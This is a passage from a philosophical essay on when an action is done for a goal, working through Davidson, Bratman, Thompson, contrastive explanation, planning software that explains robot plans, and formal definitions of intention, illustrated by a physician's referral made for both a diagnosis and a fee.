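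This covers the cases of the overlooked X-ray, the test that fails and the gambler. Davidson's main argument, though, concerns people who have a reason but don't act on it. A driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal, knows how to, and raises his arm. The philosopher A. I. Melden had suggested that in this context the driver is signalling, and that this explains why he raised his arm. Davidson answered that the context leaves open why he raised it. He might have been waving to a friend. Likewise, a physician may want a diagnosis and believe that the referral will lead to one, yet send the record only for the fee. According to Davidson, an agent acts for a reason only if he acts *because* of it, and he thought that anyone who denied that this "because" was causal had to give another account of it.

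But the right belief and desire must also cause the action in the right way, and it is hard to say what that way is. In Stout's example, we can suppose that the person's concern about the hazard provokes the threat. Then his belief and desire cause him to wash the dishes, by way of the threat, but he still doesn't wash them to remove the hazard. In a footnote to his 1963 paper, Davidson looked forward to a full set of conditions for intentional action. In the introduction to the book, he calls the footnote optimistic and says that a later essay contradicts it.

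Scott Sehon gives a non-causal account of this "because". As Stoutland explains in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon asks what the agent would have done if the two goals had conflicted. For example, would the physician still have sent the record if it had helped the diagnosis but lost the practice money? *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* adds that a causal theory can explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another only by saying that the first was motivationally stronger, which opponents of the theory can also say. So Davidson's cases show that the agent must act on the reason, but not that reasons are causes.

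The second position can also ask too much of the agent. In one of Butterfill's examples, we see the last bus about to leave and start running. We may not have thought that we would reach it in time or that the driver would see us and wait, but we were certainly running for the bus. Infants, dogs and rats also act for goals, and Butterfill sees no sign that they can reflect on reasons. He concludes that there are two kinds of purposive action. The Teleologists are right about actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable, and the Mentalists are right about those that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable.

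This leaves out an unreflective agent that gets things wrong. A dog that digs in the wrong place for a buried bone isn't reflecting on its reasons, and digging there won't get it the bone. We need to mention how things seem to the dog, but that need not include a thought about reasons. Okrent makes a similar point about lions in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*. A hunting lion tends to crouch when a buffalo is upwind, but only if it notices where the buffalo is, so its perception and desire explain the crouch. The lion doesn't also have to be aware that it has a reason.

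Philosophers disagree about whether simpler creatures act for goals. Okrent thinks wasps do, without having beliefs. Sehon doesn't think a wasp directs its behaviour at all, though he thinks a cat does.

### A place in the plan

The third position is that a step is for a goal if it is part of the agent's plan for reaching that goal. Richard Taylor (not the Charles Taylor who explained goals by what they require) connected purpose with planning in *Action and Purpose* (1966). Tschantz and colleagues adopt a version of this idea, and their survey supports it over a test of whether the action improved the outcome.

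The best-known planning theory of intention comes from Bratman (1987), who treats intentions as elements of partial plans. His later article *Planning and the Stability of Intention* describes a man who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but still has to work out how to get to the airport. He is meeting a friend in the afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limo, so he weighs the speed of a cab against the cost of a bus. Whichever he takes is for getting home, because he chose it to fill that gap in his plan.

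The planning view is useful where an agent has the right belief and desire but doesn't rely on the step. Suppose a physician wants a diagnosis and knows that the practice could provide one, but intends to get it from a scan instead. If the physician also sends the practice the record for the fee, sending it isn't part of the plan for reaching a diagnosis.

But an agent can do what he planned to do for a reason other than the plan. The person with the dirty dishes may have planned to wash them that evening to remove the hazard. If the threat comes first and is the only thing that makes him wash them, the plan isn't why he does it. So the planning view also needs Davidson's "because".

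A plan can also contain steps that the agent knows are useless. A physician might plan, under the heading "diagnosis", to take an X-ray, repaint the waiting room and send off the record. The repainting is in the plan, but it isn't for the diagnosis unless the physician thinks it might help. To exclude it, we have to say that a step belongs to the plan *as* something that may help to reach the goal, and that again requires a belief or something like one.

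An animal, such as a dog digging for a bone, may have no plans of the kind Bratman describes. He is writing about agents "like us", who have limited time to think and need to coordinate with other people and with their own future actions.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) proposes a less demanding notion of planning, taken from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from the difference between expected and actual outcomes. Planning in this sense is simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. The evidence comes from tasks in which an agent's first choice affects which options it will have for its second. When experimenters change the rewards at the second stage, agents' first choices change too.

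The paper uses this to argue, against Bratman, that agents select means and ends together rather than settling on an end and then looking for means. If so, someone may decide in a single calculation that they want a drink and how to pick it up, and they would still be reaching for the glass in order to drink. If planning requires only simulation, some animals may plan. If they don't plan but still act for goals, then an action doesn't need a place in a plan to count as being for a goal.

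### The physician who sends the record from habit

According to a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman holds that once we have adopted a plan, we need a special reason to give it up. His example is someone who decides to go to the theatre, arrives to find the tickets more expensive than expected, and has to decide whether to think again. People mostly rely on habit instead of deliberating about whether to reconsider. This can be reasonable even when reconsidering would have changed their minds, because reconsidering takes time and can upset their other plans.

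Bratman asks whether such people act rationally, but his point also helps with the physician. Suppose the physician decides in the morning to take an X-ray and send it to the practice. The X-ray is clear. The physician sees this but sends it as planned, without asking whether the referral is still worth making. The referral is still for a diagnosis. The physician had the information needed to see that it was idle, but hadn't drawn that conclusion.

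The physician in the bottom right of the table *has* drawn it, but presses "send" anyway because that is what always comes after an X-ray. On Millikan's approach, we might say that this referral was also for a diagnosis, since the habit formed because earlier referrals led to diagnoses.

That may well be what the habit is for, but the physician was no longer trying to find anything out by sending the record. The physician was like a commuter who sets out for the shops on a Saturday and absent-mindedly takes the turning for the office. The habit exists because the turning leads to the office, but the commuter doesn't take it in order to get there, since they are trying to go to the shops.

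### Following a recipe

Many routines come from other people. Suppose a cook follows an old cake recipe that says to sift the flour, but with modern flour, sifting makes no difference to this cake. The cook doesn't know that, and doesn't know what sifting is supposed to do either. Is the cook sifting the flour for the cake?

The philosopher Michael Thompson suggests a simple answer in *Life and Action* (2008). We often explain one action by another that is still going on, as in "I'm breaking eggs because I'm making an omelette." Thompson calls this *naive* action explanation and contrasts it with *sophisticated* explanation, in which we mention what the agent wants or intends. In a typical naive explanation, the action being explained is part of the action that explains it. So we might say that the cook is sifting because the cook is making a cake, and sifting is part of how this cook makes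 it.

A step can be part of an action already under way, as well as a means to a separate, later result. When someone breaks eggs for an omelette, the omelette comes later, but they are already making it. So we can explain the step without waiting to see whether they reach the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* points out that "I was making a salad" can be true even if a phone call interrupted me and there was never a salad.

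One objection closely resembles the argument from false beliefs. In an example from *Naive and sophisticated action theories* (Speaks 2009), someone gets a knife "because I'm making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich", and then finds that there is no jelly. If no such sandwich was being made, the explanation is false. Yet the person had a reason for getting the knife, so the reason must have been *wanting* to make a sandwich, and presumably the reason is the same when there is jelly.

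Thompson replies that, by the same reasoning, nobody ever has a reason to *get* a knife, only to *try* to get one, since all the knives might have been dirty. Speaks observes that this shows something is wrong with the argument but not what. Thompson also replies that wanting and intending are less different from acting than they seem. On the encyclopedia's reading, "I want to make a sandwich" is a way of saying that making one is still at a very early stage.

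Whether or not these replies work, we can't tell from the part-whole relation which steps were for the goal. Buying eggs isn't part of making an omelette, as Thompson notes, but people do it for the omelette. People also do many things while making a cake, such as humming, that aren't part of making it.

Zheng's *A New Kind of Action Explanation and The Life of Complex Action* (2021) draws on Anton Ford's distinction between the *phases* of an action, its successive stages, and its *parts*, the actions done during them. The cook's humming happens during a phase but isn't a part, and to explain why, we have to mention that the cook is trying to make the cake. Zheng also describes someone who breaks two eggs with no thought of an omelette and then happens to mix them with milk. These actions aren't parts of a larger one, even though one follows the other.

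Zheng also discusses answers that refer to an earlier step, such as "I'm laying bricks because I've laid the foundation." These answers explain the timing of a step to someone who already knows the goal, in this case building a house. People who follow an inherited routine can often give no other answer. A cook who is asked why they are sifting may say, "Because I've weighed the flour, and sifting is next."

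The recipe doesn't say what sifting is for, but the cook doesn't need to know. If the cook is following the recipe to make a cake, and trusts that its lines are there for a reason, the sifting is for the cake. This holds even if the cook suspects that some line is useless but doesn't know which, because each line might still matter.

If a cook knows that this flour needs no sifting, sifting is still part of following the recipe, and following the recipe is still how the cook is making the cake. But the cook doesn't think that sifting does anything for the cake, so sifting has the same standing as the painting on the physician's list. It may still be for some other goal. For example, sifting is necessary if the cook wants to make the cake exactly as their grandmother did.

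Checklists often have a goal of this further kind. A nurse may know that one line of a safety checklist doesn't apply to this patient and still read it out for the safety of later patients, because people who get used to skipping lines will sooner or later skip one that matters. Bratman likewise judges habits of reconsideration by their long-term effects instead of case by case.

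## If another step would have served as well, what explains this one?

Suppose the X-ray is unclear and the physician correctly believes that the referral and the scan would work equally well. The physician makes the referral. The goal of a diagnosis explains why the physician ordered a test, but it would have explained a scan just as well. Does it explain why the physician chose the referral over the scan?

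### Hempel's problem of functional equivalents

Philosophers of biology have similar trouble with organs. It seems natural to say that animals have hearts because hearts circulate the blood, but other things could circulate blood too. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised this problem of *functional equivalents* in 1959. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, sets out the form of argument that Hempel was examining. For the heart, it would go:

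- This animal is functioning adequately.
- It functions adequately only if its blood circulates.
- If it had a heart, its blood would circulate.
- So it has a heart.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else might be circulating the blood. We could make the argument valid by changing the third premise to "Its blood would circulate *only* if it had a heart", but that is false, since surgeons can use artificial pumps. Restricting the premise to normal circumstances might make it true, but a similar premise about kidneys would still be false. The function of your left kidney is to remove waste from your blood, yet normally your right kidney could do this without it. Cummins points out that if only necessary organs had functions, the left kidney would have no function in anyone with two working kidneys.

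The problem arises on Hempel's view that explanations are deductions. *Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* argues that it also affects etiological accounts, such as Millikan's, which explain a trait by what it did in the past.

A parallel argument about the physician has the same gap. The physician wants a diagnosis and will get one only if some test reveals the problem. A referral would reveal it, so the physician makes the referral. All that really follows is that the physician orders *some* test that would reveal it, much as we could infer only that the animal has some means of circulating its blood. (This is also as far as we got with the reply that one or other of the alternatives is necessary.)

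Cummins thinks the gap is serious only if we insist that an explanation must be a deduction. His main objection is that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to how it came to be there. We can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. This objection doesn't apply to deliberate actions. "Because it casts a shadow that shows the time" is a good answer to why a sundial has an upright piece in the middle, since it gives the reason someone put it there. If the upright is a chunk of masonry that fell from a ruined building, the answer is wrong, even if people have told the time by it for centuries.

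The physician's belief that the practice can find the problem comes before the referral and can help explain it, even if a scan would have found the problem too. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Wesley Salmon explains a trip to a particular Italian grocery by his desire for fresh pasta and his belief that the shop was a good place to get it. That explanation would be correct even if there were an equally good shop next door.

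The existence of equivalents can even support explaining an action by its goal, as it did when Bennett's bear went to the carcass once the fruit had gone. Salmon reports that the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite called this feature of goal-directed behaviour "plasticity". If the physician would have ordered a scan had the practice been closed, that is some evidence that the referral was for a diagnosis.

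An agent's goal can still leave unexplained why they chose one means rather than another. Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, gives an example from the history of indulgences, by which the Church released people from punishment for their sins. A "jubilee indulgence" for pilgrims to Rome brought in huge sums in 1300. The popes had meant to offer it once every hundred years, but they cut the interval to 50, then 33, and then 25. Their desire for money may explain why they shortened the interval, but Hempel calls this at most a partial explanation, because it doesn't show why they chose those particular numbers.

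### Picking and choosing

Sometimes there is no further reason. "Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes two ways of settling on an option. People *choose* when they decide on the basis of reasons, and *pick* when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives, like a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans. In another of Ullmann-Margalit's examples, someone offers you a bowl of candies that you believe are identical. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none.

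You have a reason to take a candy, but no reason to take this one rather than the one beside it. You still take this one in order to eat it, just as the eggs were for breakfast no matter how the person picked them.

Something may still explain why you took that candy. Perhaps it was closest to your hand. But this would be a cause of your taking it rather than one of your reasons, and you might not be aware of it. Similarly, if the hospital's software lists the private practice above the scanner, that may be why an indifferent physician clicks on it. The layout of the screen would help to explain the referral, but it isn't something the referral was *for*.

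Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also thought it could be rational to pick between options that do differ. For example, a traveller may reasonably book a hotel without comparing the options in detail, to save time and effort.

However, choosing between interchangeable steps is not always a case of picking. Steps are interchangeable if they would serve a particular goal equally well, but picking requires strict indifference, which means having no preference between them on any grounds. The cans of soup are alike in every way that matters to the shopper. The referral and the scan are equally good ways of reaching a diagnosis, but the physician owns the practice, which may be a reason to prefer one of them.

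### Rather than what?

"Why did the physician make the referral?" doesn't specify what we are comparing the referral with. Bas van Fraassen illustrates this kind of ambiguity in *The Pragmatics of Explanation* with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" We might be asking why Adam ate it rather than giving it back to Eve, or why he ate it rather than some other fruit. His hunger answers the first question but not the second. Van Fraassen calls the alternatives we have in mind the *contrast class*. *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) adds to the story that Adam was hungry enough to eat the first edible thing Eve handed him.

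A step can be for a goal even when choosing it over an alternative is not. Adam ate the apple to satisfy his hunger, but he didn't eat the apple *rather than a pear* to satisfy his hunger, because a pear would have satisfied it too.

Some philosophers think that reasons for action always depend on a comparison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* illustrates this with a charity that gets only 20% of its donations to the people who need them. The aim of relieving hunger gives you a reason to donate to this charity rather than buy an expensive dinner, but not to choose it over a reliable charity. Opponents can reply that the aim gives you a reason to donate to either charity, but a stronger reason to donate to the reliable one.

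We can use the comparison without settling that debate. The physician in the earlier example wanted to reach a diagnosis, which explains why they made the referral rather than ordering no test. They chose the referral over a more reliable scan to spare a frightened patient the scanner.

It is harder to say in general what answers a question of the form "Why A rather than B?" In *Making a Difference*, Lipton discusses an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Lewis's desire to go somewhere he had good friends was a cause of his trip. But he had good friends in Oxford too, so the invitation from Monash explains why he went there *rather than* to Oxford, and his desire to be among friends doesn't. Lewis's rule was that we should cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative.

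Lipton objects that Oxford might have invited Lewis as well. In that case, the Monash invitation wouldn't explain Lewis's choice, but it would still satisfy Lewis's rule, since it wouldn't have caused him to go to Oxford. Lipton suggests we instead look for a cause on one side with nothing corresponding to it on the other. He admits this is too simple as it stands, partly because it is hard to define "corresponding".

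Still, the suggestion works well for the physician's case. The aim of reaching a diagnosis is like Lewis's wish to be among friends, because it counts in favour of both options. The fee is like the invitation from Monash, provided that only the referral pays. If the physician had a share in the scanner and would have earned the same from a scan, the fee wouldn't explain why the physician preferred the referral.

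### When the fee breaks the tie

Suppose the physician needs some test, considers the two equally good, and makes the referral because it pays. Was the referral for a diagnosis, for profit, or for both?

A man who could just as easily have taken a taxi, but ran because he enjoys running, was still running to catch his train. The auditor might say that the referral was for profit, because a scan would have served the patient just as well, so only the fee can explain the referral. But the same argument would apply to any tie-breaker, so it would also imply that the man wasn't running to catch his train.

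The physician preferred the referral because of the fee. By Duff's test, the fee was therefore a goal, because the referral would have partly failed without it. This is so even though the physician might say that the referral was for a diagnosis and that the fee only settled which test to order. The fee would have been a side effect if the physician had picked the referral without thinking about money and been pleased about the fee later.

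It helps to split the question in two:

| The question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Why did the physician make a referral rather than order no test? | The aim of a diagnosis |
| Why did the physician make a referral rather than order a scan? | The fee |

The referral was for both the diagnosis and the fee. The goal of a diagnosis explains why there was a test at all, and the fee explains why the physician chose this one. If the physician hadn't wanted a diagnosis, there would have been no test, assuming the fee wasn't enough to make this physician test a patient who didn't need it. Without the fee, there would still have been a test, and the physician might even have made the same referral, being indifferent between the options and having to pick one. So the fee can be one of the referral's goals even though the physician might have made the referral without it.

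We have to word the first question carefully. If we asked why the physician made a referral rather than none, the aim of getting a diagnosis wouldn't fully answer the question, because the physician would otherwise have ordered the scan.

People can easily answer one of these questions when asked the other. Asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton is said to have replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything. The physician who tells the auditor that the referral was "to reach a diagnosis" makes the opposite mistake. That answer is true, and it may satisfy the insurer, which wants to know whether there was a medical reason for a test. But the auditor wants to know why the record went to the physician's own practice when the hospital had a scanner.

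If the scan had been the better test, the fee would have outweighed that advantage instead of just breaking a tie. A physician who chooses a test with an 80% chance of a diagnosis over one with a 95% chance because the first pays a fee is still trying to reach a diagnosis, but is giving up some of the patient's chances for money. (Formal tests for several goals have to handle such trade-offs as well as ties.) The physician may also consider the tests equally good only because one of them pays.

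### How planning programs answer "Why A rather than B?"

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people computer-made plans from three settings and collected 168 questions about them. About 90% were contrastive questions about particular decisions. In 75 questions, the most common kind, people asked why the plan used an action at all. In another 35, they asked why it used one action rather than a specific alternative in the same situation.

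To answer such a question, their software adds the user's alternative to the planning problem as a requirement, finds a new plan that meets it, and presents the two plans for comparison. In their main example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, deliver pallets to shelves in a warehouse. In the original plan, which takes about 20 units of time, Tom goes to a shelf where a pallet is waiting, but Jerry collects the pallet later. A user might ask why Tom doesn't collect it. The software finds a plan in which Tom does, but it takes about 23.5 units, so the answer is that using Tom would be slower.

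The user might also ask why Tom makes a seemingly idle move to another shelf after finishing its work. When the software forbids the move, the new plan again takes about 23.5 units, because Tom is now in Jerry's way. This differs slightly from the leave-one-out test, since the software can change the rest of the plan to make up for the missing step.

If the two plans are equally good, comparing them doesn't explain why the program produced one rather than the other. The explanation may be the order in which the program considered the possible actions. Krarup and colleagues note that this order can depend on details such as how the software stores the actions. Like the layout of the physician's screen, the order would be a cause of the choice but not a reason for it.

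Some newer systems shorten the comparison. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) proposes a method that reports only the differences between two plans. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which is about programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions, treats a contrastive question as a filter on a fuller explanation. This is sensible if the user already knows the goal. But a list of only the differences between the referral and the scan would include the fee and leave out the diagnosis. Anyone who took the list for a complete explanation would conclude, like the auditor, that the referral was only for profit.

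Forcing the user's alternative into a plan can also produce a useless comparison. Suppose the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, which isn't the destination of either pallet. The software can add this step by having Tom go to shelf 4, set it up, come back, and carry on as before. The new plan takes about 23 units, but the extra time comes only from a pointless detour. A user who asks about shelf 4 probably thinks that setting it up could help, and this comparison doesn't test that idea. Likewise, if the auditor asks why the physician didn't order a scan, a plan in which the physician makes the referral, orders a scan as well, and ignores the result doesn't answer the question.

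Krarup and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version, in which the forced step has to contribute to a goal. The software marks every fact that the forced step makes true. If a later step relies on a marked fact, it marks that step's effects too. It accepts a plan only if at least one goal is marked, meaning that a chain of effects connects the forced step to that goal.

For shelf 4, the stricter version gives a plan that takes about 29 units. Tom sets up the shelf, fetches a pallet, unloads it there, loads it again and delivers it to its destination. In this plan, setting up the shelf passes the leave-one-out test, because Tom can't unload a pallet onto a shelf that isn't ready. But there was no point in unloading it there, because the pallet still arrives if we remove the setting up, the unloading and the reloading together.

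To rule out detours like this, the software would have to find a group of removable steps, forbid one of them, plan again, and repeat this with the new plan. It could stop when it found a plan that included setting up shelf 4 and had no removable group, or when it had tried every possibility. We could tell the user that setting up shelf 4 wouldn't help only if the software had tried every possibility without finding such a plan.

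## What if the step served more than one goal?

A physician who makes a referral partly for the diagnosis and partly for the fee takes one step for two goals. Whether this is allowed can depend on how a rule is worded. Tschantz and colleagues distinguish rules that forbid an action for a particular purpose from rules that allow it only for listed purposes. Yahoo, for example, promised not to use the content of emails for marketing, while US medical privacy law lets hospitals use records only for certain purposes, such as treatment and billing. The physician's referral would break both a rule against sharing records for profit and a rule that allowed sharing them only for treatment, even though treatment was one of its goals. So an auditor who finds one goal that explains the step still has to check for others.

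We can look for the other goals by reversing the leave-one-out test. We remove a goal instead of a step, and ask whether the agent would still take the step. If so, the goal is *redundant* for that step. In their 2011 report, Tschantz and colleagues write that "we expect planning to be parsimonious", and they suggest combining the two tests. For an action to be for a purpose, the action must be necessary for the purpose when the other actions are held fixed, and the agent must not have been willing to take the action without that purpose.

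### When either goal would have been enough

Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, describes a politician who volunteers at a food bank both to help her career and to relieve suffering. Either motive would have been enough. If we remove one, she still volunteers, so each goal is redundant, and the combined test implies that she volunteers for neither. This case has the same structure as the double-test version, but with redundant goals instead of redundant steps.

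There are two ways to test a motive against its rival. Benjamin Ferguson suggested imagining that the rival motive is absent, as it would be if the press ignored the politician's visit. Barbara Herman imagined the motives in conflict, as they would be if the press planned to call the politician a hypocrite because welfare cuts she helped pass drove people to the food bank. The politician might volunteer in the first case and stay at home in the second.

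Fearnley wants to know whether the politician deserves praise, and prefers the test that includes conflicts. On her view, the politician deserves it if her concern for the hungry is robust enough that she would also have volunteered in a range of normal circumstances where her career pulled the other way. That may be right about praise, but a conflict shows how strong a goal is, not whether the agent had it. A politician who would have stayed at home to avoid a bad story may still have gone partly to relieve suffering. (Sehon's question, whether the physician would have sent the record at a loss, has the same limitation.)

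### When removing a goal changes too much

Removing a goal can also change a step that wasn't for that goal. Tschantz and colleagues imagine that Yahoo renames its games site because the new name will be easier to market. It then tells the site's users, including children, so that they can update their bookmarks. Yahoo has promised not to contact children for marketing. Without the marketing goal, Yahoo would not have renamed the site or sent the message, but the message was for customer service. Tschantz and colleagues explain this by dividing planning into stages, an idea they take from Bratman. Yahoo first decided to rename the site for marketing. That decision created a new problem, and Yahoo contacted the children to solve it.

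They also give a harder case, in which the agent considers both goals at once. A man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York, and a conference in Washington has invited him to lecture and offered to pay his travel expenses. He could drive to either city, but he has time to attend both events only if he flies to both. Driving to an event is worth 2 to him, flying to it is worth 1, and missing it is worth 0.

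With these numbers, flying to both events is worth 1 + 1 = 2, which is no better than driving to one. To give him a reason to fly, let's say flying to each event is worth 1.5. Then he flies to both, for a total of 3.

| What the traveller considers | What he does |
|---|---|
| Only the meeting | Drives to New York |
| Only the lecture | Drives to Washington |
| Both | Flies to both |

Neither host wants to pay for the flight to Washington. The conference's auditor can point out that the traveler would have driven there without the meeting, so the flight wasn't *only* for the lecture. The employer has even less reason to pay, since the traveler didn't need that flight to get to New York.

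If we judge what a flight was for by removing a goal and seeing what changes, each flight was for both events. Without the lecture, he wouldn't have flown to New York, so that flight was for the lecture. Without the meeting, he wouldn't have flown to Washington, so that flight was for the meeting. But it would be odd to bill the conference for a flight to New York.

Planning in stages doesn't help here, because if he had considered New York first, he would have decided to drive there and then declined the lecture. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the Washington flight was for the lecture, with the constraint that it must not make him miss the meeting. They think capturing this would take a better model of how people plan for several purposes.

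Their combined test does better than they suggest. If we remove the New York flight and keep the Washington one, he still gives the lecture. The New York flight is therefore redundant for the lecture, so under the test it isn't for the lecture. The test also gives the right answer about Yahoo's message, which did nothing for marketing.

But it fails on an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, which *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008) retells. Some people want to throw a party to have fun. The party will make a big mess, and they wouldn't throw it if they had to clean up alone, but their friends will feel indebted and help. The friends wouldn't help without a party, and the hosts wouldn't throw a party without the help, so the help passes both halves of the test. Yet the hosts don't throw the party in order to get help cleaning up. Kamm says they act *because*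 their friends will help, but not *in order that* their friends help.

### Giving the agent the outcome for free

Another approach is to suppose that the outcome is guaranteed and ask whether the agent still has a reason to act. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

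(Some logics of intention have trouble with Bob, because they imply that people intend whatever necessarily follows from what they intend. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) notes that researchers have long considered this principle too strong.)

The idea comes from an earlier paper, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They noticed that we can't always test outcomes one at a time. In their example, Louis wants to kill both Rufus and Sibella, so he plants a bomb at the table where they are having lunch. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. So if we test each death separately, neither counts as intended.

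They therefore test *sets* of outcomes. In Ward and colleagues' version, an agent who does A intends an outcome if it belongs to some set of outcomes that meets two conditions:

1. If another action were guaranteed to produce the whole set, that action would be at least as good for the agent as A.
2. No smaller part of the set would be enough to make it so.

Louis would still have a reason to plant the bomb if only one of the deaths were going to happen anyway, but not if both were. He therefore intends both deaths.

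The definition also works for the party. Suppose the fun adds 3 to the party's value, and cleaning up subtracts 4 if the hosts do it alone or 1 if their friends help. With help, the party is worth 3 − 1 = 2, and staying at home is worth 0. If the hosts could have the fun without a party, staying at home would be worth 3, more than the party, so they intend the fun. If their friends' help were guaranteed, staying at home would still be worth 0, because there would be no mess. The hosts therefore don't intend the help, even though they wouldn't have thrown the party without it.

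### A gift that costs 1

Ward and colleagues also describe Alice giving to charity because she wants to help people, to seem like a good person to her friends, and to get a tax deduction. Let's leave out the deduction and say the gift costs her 1. The first number in each row is what helping people is worth to her, and the second is what her friends' good opinion is worth.

| Benefits | Giving | Keeping the money, with the help guaranteed | Keeping it, with the good opinion guaranteed | Keeping it, with both guaranteed | What she intends |
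|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Both, as a pair |
| 2 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Only the help |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Both, each by itself |

In the first row, guaranteeing one benefit isn't enough to make keeping the money as good as giving it, since keeping it would then be worth 2 and giving it is worth 3. Guaranteeing both is enough, so she intends both. In the second row, guaranteeing the help is enough by itself, since keeping the money would then be worth 2 and giving it is worth 1.5. Guaranteeing her friends' opinion isn't enough by itself, and the pair isn't the smallest set that works, so she intends only the help.

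Ward and colleagues introduce sets by pointing out that any one reason may be too weak to make the agent act. With only two benefits, this isn't where we need them. In the third row, neither benefit is worth the cost, and testing each separately works perfectly well. We need sets in the first row, where either benefit would have been enough. (With three or more benefits, we may need sets in both situations.)

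An everyday paraphrase of the definition can easily lose this part. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' account and restates it as a practical question, asking whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were going to occur regardless. In the first row, Alice would still have given if her friends were going to admire her anyway. She therefore didn't intend to win their admiration according to the practical question, although she did according to the full definition.

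### Wanting something without its counting

Perhaps her friends' good opinion should not drop out in the second row, since Alice wanted it, knew the gift would win it, and gave. If the gift had cost 0.4 instead of 1, the definition would have counted their opinion as intended, because giving would be worth 2.1, while keeping the money with the help guaranteed would be worth only 2. It seems odd that a cheaper gift should give her an extra goal when she cares about her friends' opinion just as much.

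This happens because, under the definition, in cases like Alice's with two separate benefits and a fixed cost, a benefit is intended if the agent wouldn't have acted without it or if it would have been enough by itself. When the gift costs 1, her friends' opinion meets neither condition, since she would have given without it and wouldn't have given for it alone. A defender of the definition could say that their opinion was just a pleasant extra.

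Her friends' opinion may have been one of Alice's goals, but we can't tell from the numbers. By Duff's test, we would ask whether she would have thought the gift a partial failure if her friends had never heard about it. She might have made sure that they heard, or she might not have thought about them until afterwards. Their opinion could be worth 0.5 to her in both cases, but it was one of her goals only in the first.

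The opposite mistake is possible in the first row. Alice might value her friends' opinion at 2, put it out of her mind, and give only to help people. The definition would still count gaining their good opinion as intended, because it assumes everything an agent values goes into every decision. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) summarizes Duff's own account of acting with an intention in three conditions: the agent wants the outcome, believes the action might bring it about, and acts *because* of that belief. A list of what outcomes are worth to Alice covers the first condition but not the third. The same problem came up with Davidson's driver, who could have a reason to signal, and raise an arm, but not for that reason.

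Intention could come in degrees, so that a small benefit counts a little instead of not at all. But there is no agreed way to do this, or even an agreed definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls consensus on a formal definition an open problem, and reports that a well-known textbook on multiagent systems calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell". The paper builds its own definition on Markov decision processes.

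The definition can also exclude a goal because the agent reaches it through another outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies for an exam. Studying lowers her utility by 1, but it will get her good grades, which add 10, and the grades will get her a job, which adds another 10. If we guarantee the grades, she also gets the job and has no reason to study. If we guarantee only the job, she still studies for the grades. The smallest set therefore contains just the grades, and the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get a job.

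Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by describing the case in more detail, separating the good grades from the sense of accomplishment they give the student. The job and the sense of accomplishment then form a smallest set, so she intends the job after all. But it is worrying that listing her feelings separately can change whether she counts as studying to get a job. Ward and colleagues also require the smallest set, so their definition has the same weakness.

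### Compared with which alternative?

Both definitions compare what the agent did with something else the agent could have done, and the choice of alternatives matters a lot for interchangeable steps. Suppose a diagnosis is worth 12 to the physician, the referral and the MRI scan would each produce one, and the time and trouble of either subtracts 1. Ignoring the fee for now, either is worth 11, and doing nothing is worth 0.

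Compared with doing nothing, the referral shows an intention to diagnose, because a guaranteed diagnosis would make doing nothing worth 12. It doesn't show that intention compared with the scan, because the scan is already as good as the referral, so the smallest set of outcomes that would make it as good is the empty set. If the scan is among the alternatives, the definition therefore implies that the physician didn't intend anything by the referral. It also implies that someone who picks one can of soup from a row of identical cans didn't intend anything by picking it.

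Now suppose that the referral also pays a fee worth 2, which makes it worth 13.

| Alternative | Its value | With a diagnosis guaranteed | With the fee guaranteed | With both guaranteed | What the physician intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 12 | 2 | 14 | The diagnosis and the fee |
| Order the scan | 11 | 11 | 13 | 13 | Only the fee |

As with tie-breakers, the answer depends on which alternative we compare the referral with. If we allow both alternatives at once, only the fee counts as intended. Guaranteeing the fee alone makes the scan as good as the referral, so the fee and the diagnosis together are no longer the smallest set that makes an alternative as good. Guaranteeing the diagnosis alone doesn't do this for either alternative. An auditor who applied the definition this way would wrongly conclude that the referral was only for profit.

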